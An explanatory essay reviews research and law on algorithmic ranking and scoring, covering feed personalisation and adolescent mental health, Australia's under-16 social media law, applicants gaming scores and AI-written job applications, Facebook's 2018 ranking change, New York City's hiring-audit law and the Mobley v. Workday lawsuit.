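In Kalra's experiment, people spent 35% less time on the Indian platform when it showed them randomly chosen posts, so personalised ranking can keep people on an app for longer. A platform can't tell from minutes or return visits whether a user is glad she stayed. She may have meant to spend some of the extra time asleep or with friends.

### Habit and self-control

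*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) uses an economic definition of addiction that combines habit formation with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app more now leads to using it more later. A self-control problem means that people plan to cut down but then fail to.

Habit and temptation make each other worse. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes a day to the time a user planned to spend on an app, and each unplanned daily minute in one week adds, through habit, half a minute a day in the next. Her unplanned use is 20 minutes a day in the first week, 30 in the second and 35 in the third, and it levels off at 40, twice what temptation alone would add.

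Several common design features make it easier to keep using a platform than to stop. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the end of the page, so she never comes to a natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video unless she stops it. Notifications bring her back when she is doing something else.

Platforms test such features by giving them to some users and comparing how the groups behave. Allcott and his co-authors point out that a feature can increase use because people enjoy it and would choose in advance to use it more, or because it tempts them into use they would rather avoid. Both kinds of feature increase time spent, so a company that judges its tests by time spent will keep both. Courts also have difficulty telling the two apart when they decide which designs are addictive, although a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over their designs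 in March 2026.

### How much use is unwanted

To measure habit and self-control separately, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

In one experiment, researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour by which members reduced their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence of habit. Another group could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

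Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% covers everything that tempts people to open these apps, including messages from friends and ordinary web browsing, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. It also comes from adults with an average age of 34, studied before short videos became so common. The figure does not imply that people would be better off without the apps. The researchers put the cost of unwanted use at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the value that users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

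### How a feed can follow a low mood

A ranker that predicts viewing time can also change what a distressed user sees. Take a girl who has had a bad day and opens a feed of short videos:

1. The feed shows her a mixture, including a video about loneliness. She watches it to the end, though she swipes past most of the others.
2. The platform records a long view. The record does not show whether she felt comforted, fascinated or worse.
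3. The ranking model raises its estimate of how long she will watch similar videos, which may include some about sadness or body image that held other users with similar histories.
4. Those videos move up her feed and displace others. She has more chances to linger on them, and the platform collects less evidence that she would have enjoyed something else.
5. If the videos lower her mood, and a low mood makes her linger longer, the next prediction will be higher still. This is performative prediction again, with her state of mind as the outcome that changes.

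An invented example shows how quickly a feed could fill with sad videos. Suppose 5% of the videos a young user sees are sad, and she watches each of them for 15 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for any other video. If the feed sets each topic's share of the next session to its share of her viewing time in the last one, the ratio of sad videos to others grows by half every session. Sad videos make up 29% of her feed after five sessions and 75% after ten. If she watched every video for equally long, the share would stay at 5%. Real feeds use many other signals and limit repetition, so the increase would be slower and less regular. It could also reverse if she got bored or told the app she was not interested.

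The evidence for this loop is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described the same pattern, in which users who interact with a kind of content are shown more of it, but the finding is provisional. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) studied Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps, partly with test accounts that imitated users aged 13, 15 and 17. In its survey of 683 adolescents, more than two-thirds in every age group had seen at least one of nine kinds of harmful content. Only 41.5% of those aged 12 and 13 used the apps' protective Youth Mode. Such survey answers cannot show how much of the harmful content came from the ranking rather than from users' own searches or their friends.

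Studies have found only weak evidence of a political rabbit hole on YouTube, which is a reason for caution. But those studies did not test videos about sadness or body image, or viewers who were already distressed.

### What happens when people cut down

To test how social media affects mental health, researchers mostly ask people to use it less and then survey them. In one large trial, Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who did so for only the first week. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 review, pooled 35 experiments with 7,160 participants in total. The table shows the improvements, measured in standard deviations.

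| Restriction | Outcome | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook (earlier trial) | Well-being | 0.09 |
| Six weeks without Facebook, compared with one | Happiness, depression and anxiety combined | 0.060 |
| Six weeks without Instagram, compared with one | Happiness, depression and anxiety combined | 0.041 |
| Payment to reduce use | Well-being | 0.09 |
| Optional time limits | Well-being | 0.04 (not significant) |
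| 35 pooled experiments | Depressive symptoms | 0.22 |
| 35 pooled experiments | Anxiety symptoms | 0.19 |

The Instagram result is also uncertain because, as the magazine Reason (2025) points out, it is not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook one. The benefits of paying people to reduce their use came mainly from better concentration, and the effects on depression and anxiety were not significant.

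An improvement of 0.22 means that a random person who cut down would have about a 56% chance of having milder symptoms than a random person who did not, compared with 50% if cutting down had no effect. For an improvement of 0.05, the chance is about 51%.

The pooled experiments may have found larger effects because they averaged only about 200 people each, and small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Participants also know whether they have given up social media, and many expect to feel better. These problems are worse without random assignment. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported that depressive symptoms fell by 24.8% during a one-week break, but this was a cohort study, so some of the fall could have happened anyway. The participants' total screen time even rose slightly.

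However, short trials could miss harm that builds up over years. The 2026 review found larger effects on depression in longer experiments, though most lasted only one to three weeks. Trials could also understate the benefit of everyone leaving a platform together, because a person who leaves while their friends stay loses contact with them.

The review estimates that a worldwide short-term reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This goes well beyond what its experiments support, because it applies results from mostly college-aged volunteers to people of every age and country. Evidence on younger teenagers is especially scarce. The British government commissioned pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds, one of which limited use to 15 minutes a day. However, Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is qualitative and does not estimate an average effect.

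None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ranking objective. Someone who deactivates Instagram loses messages, advertisements and other people's photographs as well as the ranked feed. A very rough guess is possible for adults. Paying people to cut their use by 39% improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and Kalra's random feed cut time by a similar amount. If ranking affected well-being only through time spent, its effect would be similarly modest. This guess compares different countries and platforms, and leaves out any harm from the content the ranking selects.

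### A small average and a harmed minority

A small average effect, such as 0.05 standard deviations, does not show how the harm is distributed. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 10 million young users. Their symptoms follow a bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations above the mean counts as severely ill. Without the platform, about 228,000 of them would be severely ill.

| Effect of the platform on symptoms | Average effect | Additional people severely ill |
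|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets worse by 0.05 | 0.05 | 28,000 |
| 5% get worse by 1, the rest do not change | 0.05 | 68,000 |
| 10% get worse by 1, the rest improve slightly | 0.05 | 110,000 |

These three cases would look the same in an experiment that reported only the average. In the last case, nine in ten users benefit, and most people who said social media was good for them would be right. The calculation also assumes that the harm falls on users at random. If it falls mainly on those already unwell, as the distress loop suggests it might, more people will become severely ill.

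The same arithmetic would apply to a benefit, so scale alone does not show that a platform does harm. But a company with hundreds of millions of young users cannot dismiss an effect just because it is small on average. Unwanted use varies widely, so the effect on mental health plausibly varies too, but researchers have not measured how many young people are badly harmed.

### The dispute over adolescents

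In *Social Media Is Harming Young People* (2026), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zachary Rausch argue that the harm is large. They separate two questions. The first is whether ordinary use is safe for adolescents today, when the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media. The second is whether social media helped cause the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety in many Western countries during the 2010s.

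They assess safety using surveys of young people, parents and clinicians, company documents, correlational studies, experiments and natural experiments. They include direct harms such as sexual extortion and cyberbullying, which they say affect millions of adolescents each year. Their case is stronger for these direct harms, because a blackmailed child can identify the cause without statistical analysis. But much of that harm comes from contact with strangers and classmates, and would continue under a chronological feed.

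Young people can less easily tell whether social media has made them depressed than whether it has kept them awake. Haidt and Rausch trust young people's own accounts because some effects of social media appear within minutes, as an allergic reaction does. That comparison fits a lost night's sleep better than depression, which they describe as developing gradually.

Sceptics emphasise how weak the associations are. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Rausch reply that such averages mix different activities and people, and that associations are clearer for girls, heavy social media use, and depression or anxiety. The table of invented effects illustrates the same problem with averages, but looking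 at many subgroups also makes it easier to find an association by chance.

Following people over time only partly resolves whether social media use causes poor mental health. PsyPost's *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* reports on a review of 153 studies, with about 360,000 participants, that linked social media to poorer mental health in young people. Such studies can establish that heavy use came first, but family conflict or loneliness might cause both the use and the later symptoms. AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026) reports on Australian research that associated moderate use with better well-being than either heavy use or none, but teenagers with no access may also differ from their classmates in other ways that affect well-being.

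Haidt and Rausch note that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson objects that graphs of such trends often cover too few years and that the trends rise and fall without a known cause. He therefore rejects the inference that social media must be responsible (*The Kids Are All Right Online*, 2026). His objection is sound about the graphs, but it does not address the experimental evidence.

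Part of the disagreement is about how much proof a government needs. Haidt and Rausch think that delaying access until 16 would do children little harm even if it proved unnecessary, but that wrongly calling social media safe would be disastrous. One public health specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* likewise argues that precaution requires reasonable signs of harm, not certainty. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution*, the psychologist Candice Odgers would rather make the platforms safer and more supportive. If ranking causes much of the harm, her approach could help without cutting teenagers off from their friends.

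### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) explain in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids* that a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without an account, but YouTube cannot personalise the feed. In principle, the law removes much of the personalised ranking while much of the content is still available to children.

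Many children kept their accounts. Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months after. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The children's frequency of social media use, sleep, well-being and psychological distress did not change significantly. The most common reason for still having an account was that the platform had not asked the child to confirm their age. In the same survey, 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

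There were some side effects. The share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared adolescents just below and just above 16 and found no clear difference in use. They had 408 participants at follow-up and had planned the sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of those just over 16 at follow-up had been 15 when the law began, so they may also have lost accounts. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

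The law may also be losing its effect. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban after four months, and only about 5% two months later. Teenagers said they would comply only if two out of three of their peers did. According to BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of the study, those who complied found it harder to keep up with friends and were more bored.

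The unchanged well-being scores are weak evidence that social media is harmless, because most children never stopped using it. They are equally weak evidence about whether collective withdrawal would help, as Haidt and Rausch expect, because the few children who left did so while their friends stayed. The regulator scheduled its twelve-month survey for November and December 2026.

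## How applicants, publishers and political parties adapt to the score

When a score determines who gets a job, a loan or an audience, people change their behaviour to raise it. This strategic adaptation is a common cause of the failures that Goodhart's law describes, and it harms some people who never tried to cheat.

### When gaming a score pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with school admissions. Children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with unread books, which raises the number without making their children any better at school.

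Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game with two moves. The institution first publishes its rule. Each person then looks at what it would cost to change her features, meaning the facts about her that the rule uses, and changes them if

cost of the change < value of being accepted

The institution wants to judge people by their original features. If it knows the costs of changing those features, it can work out how far people can change them and make its rule stricter to allow for that. For a broad class of costs, which includes the price of books, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for finding a rule close to the best possible one. For costs in general, they proved that even an approximately best rule is too hard to compute. They tried their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even if spammers adapted only a little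 and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

Companies often keep their formulas secret to prevent gaming, but secrets leak, and outsiders can learn a lot about a rule from its decisions. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

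### What a higher cut-off costs honest people

Suppose a lender wants to accept people with a true score of at least 60, and a loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant. Asha and Ben both have a true score of 65 and would repay. Carl has 55 and would default. All three can raise their measured scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by opening accounts they do not need. Each extra point costs Asha and Carl $50, but it costs Ben $100 because he has less spare time and money.

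| Cut-off | Asha (65, would repay) | Ben (65, would repay) | Carl (55, would default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost | Pays $250 and passes |
| 70 | Pays $250 and passes | Pays $500 and passes | Pays $750 and passes |
| 80 | Pays $750 and passes | Would need $1,500, gives up | Would need $1,250, gives up |

Raising the cut-off to 70 keeps nobody out and costs Asha and Ben $750 between them. Raising it to 80 excludes Carl, but also Ben. If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000, as in the earlier lending example, moving the cut-off from 60 to 80 turns a $4,000 loss into a $1,000 gain. The lender therefore has a strong financial reason to raise it, even though Ben loses a loan he would have repaid and Asha pays $750 to get one she already deserved.

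Milli and Miller's team define the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to pass it, whether or not they pay. In the example, it rises from zero to $375 and then $1,125. They prove that if higher scores always cost more to reach, any cut-off that deals with gaming better than the ordinary one also increases the burden. The gap between people like Asha and people like Ben grows as well, from zero to $250 and then $750. It can grow even if everyone pays the same price per point, because the qualified members of one group may start with lower scores.

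Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid theirs. A higher cut-off would therefore put a larger share of these Black borrowers below it, and by more points. The researchers had to assume what borrowers pay to gain an extra point, so their results show the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars. The results also do not establish how often lenders raise cut-offs because applicants game their scores.

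An institution can accept some gaming to reduce the burden on applicants, even if a different cut-off would suit it better. It can also stop using a feature that is expensive for applicants and adds little accuracy. Milli and colleagues mention universities that drop standardised tests, which can cost an applicant hundreds of dollars.

### When adapting is a real improvement

Hardt's model assumes that people change their features without changing their merit, as when someone buys books and never reads them. This assumption is often false for credit. A borrower who sets up automatic payments to protect her score is also less likely to miss a payment, which is what the lender wanted. In a field experiment by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers, the lender told some borrowers that they could look up their FICO score. Those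 borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose.

Whether people improve or game a score also depends on how many scores they face. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which gaming raises one score a lot and real improvement raises every score a little. Suppose a week of gaming adds 10 points to one score, while a week of learning adds 4 points to every score. If all employers use that one score, applicants gain more by gaming it. If they all use the average of five different scores, gaming adds only 2 points and learning still adds 4. If five employers each use a different score, the better choice is less clear, because an applicant needs only one job and may do best by gaming one employer's score.

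A shared score is therefore not always easier to game than several separate ones. Whether it relies on things that are hard to fake matters more, and a new technology can within months make such things easy to fake.

### AI-written applications

Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take some effort. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action that takes effort can reveal ability if able people find it easier than others do. By this reasoning, employers could learn something about an applicant's ability from a tailored letter, even if they did not value the letter itself.

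In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs made between 2021 and 2024 on Freelancer.com, where workers around the world bid for short online jobs. They used a language model to grade how closely each application letter addressed the job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering her bid by about $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Employers valued the tailoring rather than good English in general. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and if they got the job they were more likely to complete it successfully.

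By 2024 the $26 had fallen to about $15, and how well a letter was tailored no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time to write.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information and everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose work when employers cannot recognise them and choose on price. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for weaker workers. These results come from a model and were not observed on the platform.

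*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies Freelancer.com's launch of the writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the others served as a comparison group. Using the tool made letters more tailored by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers with access may also have received about 5% more callbacks, though that estimate is fragile. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers could not tell which letters had been written with the tool, so workers who tailored their letters without it also lost much of the benefit.

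Employers turned instead to the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews. Its link with callbacks rose by 22%. A reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers do not have one. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, whereas wages fell by 5% in the simulation. Their data end five months after the tool's launch, and workers used it for only 17% of letters, so employers had lost only part of the information that the simulation removes.

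AI also makes it easier to apply for more jobs. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job drew 28.9 applications before ChatGPT and 62.7 afterwards. Each application became less than half as likely to succeed, so a worker would need to send about 2.2 times as many to win the same amount of work. Every extra application then lowers the chances of the rest. Employers looked at about 17 applications per job, up from 12, but this was a smaller share of the total. The writing tools may not explain the whole increase, because the figures only compare two periods. Applications have also risen outside freelancing, with LinkedIn reporting a 45% increase in one year, according to a 2025 New York Times article that Cui and colleagues cite.

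Employers who receive too many similar cover letters have a reason to buy screening software, which in turn gives applicants who expect it a reason to write their résumés with software. Applicants may also benefit from using the same model as the employer. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang reported in 2025 that language models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the content was of similar quality. In their simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

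Someone who writes her own résumé is then in Ben's position, with the same merit and a lower score. If many employers use one model, she has the same disadvantage at all of them. It is unknown how large this effect is in real hiring. It may be fairly easy to reduce, since Xu and colleagues more than halved the preference with simple changes to the procedure. But these changes would not reduce the number of applications, so employers would still have a reason to automate.

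### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Publishers and politicians adapt to feeds as applicants adapt to screening. The best-known case began in January 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact. Adam Mosseri, the head of the news feed, said publicly that news people shared and discussed would gain at the expense of news they only read.

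Internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how Facebook scored interactions with posts. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, according to Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). Interactions between friends counted for more than those between strangers. The documents quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) also describe a "downstream" prediction. For a post from a newspaper or a politician, the system estimated whether a user would reshare it and set off further reactions among her friends, and gave much less weight to whether she would like the post herself.

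The Journal also reported from the documents that Facebook's researchers had warned of unhealthy effects on political and news content, and had found misinformation and violent material to be unusually common among reshared posts. Employees proposed removing the downstream prediction. Facebook removed it for political and health content, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change if it would noticeably reduce interactions.

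The evidence that publishers and parties changed what they posted is weaker, because it consists mostly of their own complaints. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to produce more of them. European parties told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

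The internal report on the parties is good evidence that they said this, but the 80% figure is one team's estimate, not a count of its posts. A party that campaigns harshly also has a motive to blame Facebook. Still, the complaints fit the published aim of the change, and some came from parties that had gained from harsher posts and disliked the result. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change had not caused them. That is a fair point about what caused the divisions, but it does not address the parties' claim that the ranking rewarded attacks.

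### How active users steer a popularity ranking

A popularity ranking can favour one-sided material even if no publisher changes anything. In the model of Germano and colleagues, people want to learn a fact, such as how well a vaccine works. Their initial opinions follow a bell curve centred on the truth, and so do the available articles. People click on articles, more often on those near the top of the list, and share an article only if it is close to their own opinion. The platform ranks articles by popularity:

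popularity = clicks + η × shares

where η is the extra weight on a share.

The crucial assumption is that people with more extreme opinions share more. In the simplest version of the formula, someone at the centre never shares, someone one standard deviation away shares a suitable article 39% of the time, and someone two standard deviations away shares it 86% of the time.

Suppose two articles each have 1,000 readers from across the public. One matches the truth, and the other is one standard deviation to one side. About 383 readers agree closely enough with the accurate article to share it, but because they are moderates, only about 15 do. Fewer readers, 242, agree that closely with the one-sided article, but about 84 share it.

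| Weight on a share (η) | Popularity of the accurate article | Popularity of the one-sided article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,075 | 1,420 |
| 30 | 1,450 | 3,520 |

When a one-sided article moves up the list, more people click on it and some share it, which moves it up again. Germano and colleagues proved that giving shares more weight in the ranking increases engagement, but also takes what people read further from the truth and widens the gap between what the two sides read. They call this "crowding out the truth". A platform that wants engagement will therefore give shares more weight than is good for its users' knowledge.

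The result reverses without the assumption about extreme users. If every reader who agreed with an article had a 20% chance of sharing it, the accurate article would get 77 shares and the one-sided article 48. Germano and colleagues accept that rewarding shares may improve information on subjects such as restaurants and films. For politics, they rely on a 2015 study of 10 million American Facebook users, which found that people at the ideological extremes shared a disproportionate amount of political news but found no such pattern for sport or entertainment. The model also assumes that the public is right on average, so an article far from the centre of opinion counts as inaccurate. On a question that most people get wrong, a high weight on shares could do less harm or even help.

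### What the surveys around 2018 can show

Facebook's change amounted to an increase in η, so Germano and colleagues looked for its effects in surveys. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, from June 2017 to June 2018. After the change, the share of the first group who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the share in the second group. The share among all respondents had started at about 36%. Affective polarization also rose, by 0.9 standard deviations according to the article's text, but by about 0.12 based on the figures in its table.

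Across six US surveys from 2016 to 2019, the share of people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, depending on the method. The starting share was about 19%.

Factors other than the ranking could explain both comparisons. Italy held a general election in March 2018, and an online campaign could have moved internet users more than others. Excluding January to March makes the Italian results slightly larger, which weakens that explanation, but the parties were still disputing who would govern until June. The Italian survey also had no question about Facebook, and its non-moderate category included anyone who chose plain "left" or "right". In the American data, moderates may have left Facebook in 2018, which would make the remaining users look more extreme even if nobody had changed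 their mind.

These surveys have one advantage over the 2020 Facebook experiments, because the 2018 change reached every user at once, along with the publishers and parties that wrote for them. If its effects also spread to people who stayed off Facebook, comparing them with users understates the total effect. But the surveys did not record what anyone saw. Even if the change made Facebook users more extreme, the results cannot show how much of this was due to very active users and how much to parties that had learned to attack.

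## Why the harm is hard to see and whom the law holds responsible

An employer knows how many applicants it rejected, but not where else they applied or what happened to them there. If forty employers use the same screening software and all reject the same person, each records one unremarkable rejection. The applicant knows about all forty, but not which of them involved software or how other applicants fared. This is an observation gap, because the harm comes from the decisions combined and each organisation sees only its own.

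Lenders have the same gap and often lack data on race as well. American rules require mortgage lenders to ask applicants their race and report it, but generally forbid asking applicants for credit cards and car loans. Anyone comparing racial groups in those markets has to guess race from surnames and addresses. Platforms keep detailed records of what users view and click, but not of any effects on non-users.

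Most discrimination law also looks at one decision-maker at a time. The four-fifths rule, for example, compares selection rates for one employer's job.

### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make some of this visible with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing on 5 July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

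The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, the same comparison used in the four-fifths rule. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires separate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 50% and keep using the tool.

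If a tool gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, an impact ratio of 82%. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, about 12.2% of group A and 7.8% of group B get interviews, and the ratio falls to 64%.

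Several employers may rely on one audit of a shared tool. According to CIO Dive, each must contribute any data it has from its own use of the tool, and the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A pooled audit can hide a large gap at one employer among small gaps at the rest, much as pymetrics' totals hid adverse impact at particular positions.

Pooling also makes it easier to distinguish a real disparity from chance. Suppose an employer has 50 applicants from each of two groups and selects 25 from one and 19 from the other. The second group's selection rate is 76% of the first's, but a gap of this size could easily be chance. If twenty employers with the same figures pool their data, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The best audit would therefore report both the pooled result and each employer's own.

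Neither result would reveal systemic rejection. An impact ratio is calculated from applications, so it is the same whether employers all reject the same people or each reject different ones. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to track individuals across employers, which Local Law 144 does not require.

The law has also had little effect in practice. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city defines narrowly to mean that the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in 2024 and found only 18 audit reports. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers were breaking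 the law, used no such tool, or had decided that their tools fell outside the definition.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports that city staff examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants rarely know when an employer has used an unaudited tool.

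### Workday as the employers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether a vendor is legally responsible for its clients' decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that his résumé names Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could indicate his race.

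No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The company denies it, and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. This answers the claim of deliberate discrimination, which the judge has already rejected, but not the remaining claim of disparate impact, because a model can discriminate through proxies for those traits.

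Mobley's first difficulty was that federal employment law applies to employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a brief supporting liability for an AI vendor, a position that Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls novel.

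The judge also limited this theory. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones. A vendor becomes an agent when its software takes part in the decision by recommending some people over others on grounds the employer did not specify. Workday replies that its customers configure the tools and decide whom to reject. SafeRent made a similar argument about landlords but settled before trial.

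Holding a vendor liable would not release the employers that use its tools. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a lawyer who advises that employers remain liable for a vendor's mistakes. But a suit against one employer covers only that employer's jobs, while a suit against the vendor can bring in evidence from all its customers.

### The age collective

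On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, in which people with similar claims may join one lawsuit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. They must also meet three conditions:

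- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

To win on disparate impact, the applicants must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that the practice caused it. Judge Lin reasoned that these questions have the same answer for everyone in the collective, because they concern one recommendation system. When Workday objected that its tools' effects would vary between employers, she answered that regions of a large company also differ, yet courts have let workers use national statistics to challenge a company-wide policy.

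That reasoning gets around the observation gap by treating decisions at many employers as the result of one policy. But it could work against the applicants at trial. If Workday's tools resembled pymetrics', with large disparities at a minority of positions and small ones elsewhere, a national average might look acceptable. The applicants would then need evidence from particular jobs, which would support Workday's view that each employer needs its own case.

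In the lawsuit, Mobley alleges that one Workday feature used pymetrics assessments trained only on a client's current employees. Workday's lawyers told the court that the feature merely connects employers to other companies' AI products.

Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its platform in the period, when it argued that the collective was too large for the court to notify its members. That total includes applications from younger people, repeat applications by the same people and rejections in which AI played no part, though press reports often describe the case as covering all 1.1 billion. The judge called the figure a rough estimate that did not reflect the collective's limits. She added that widespread discrimination, if it happened, would be no reason not to notify the people affected.

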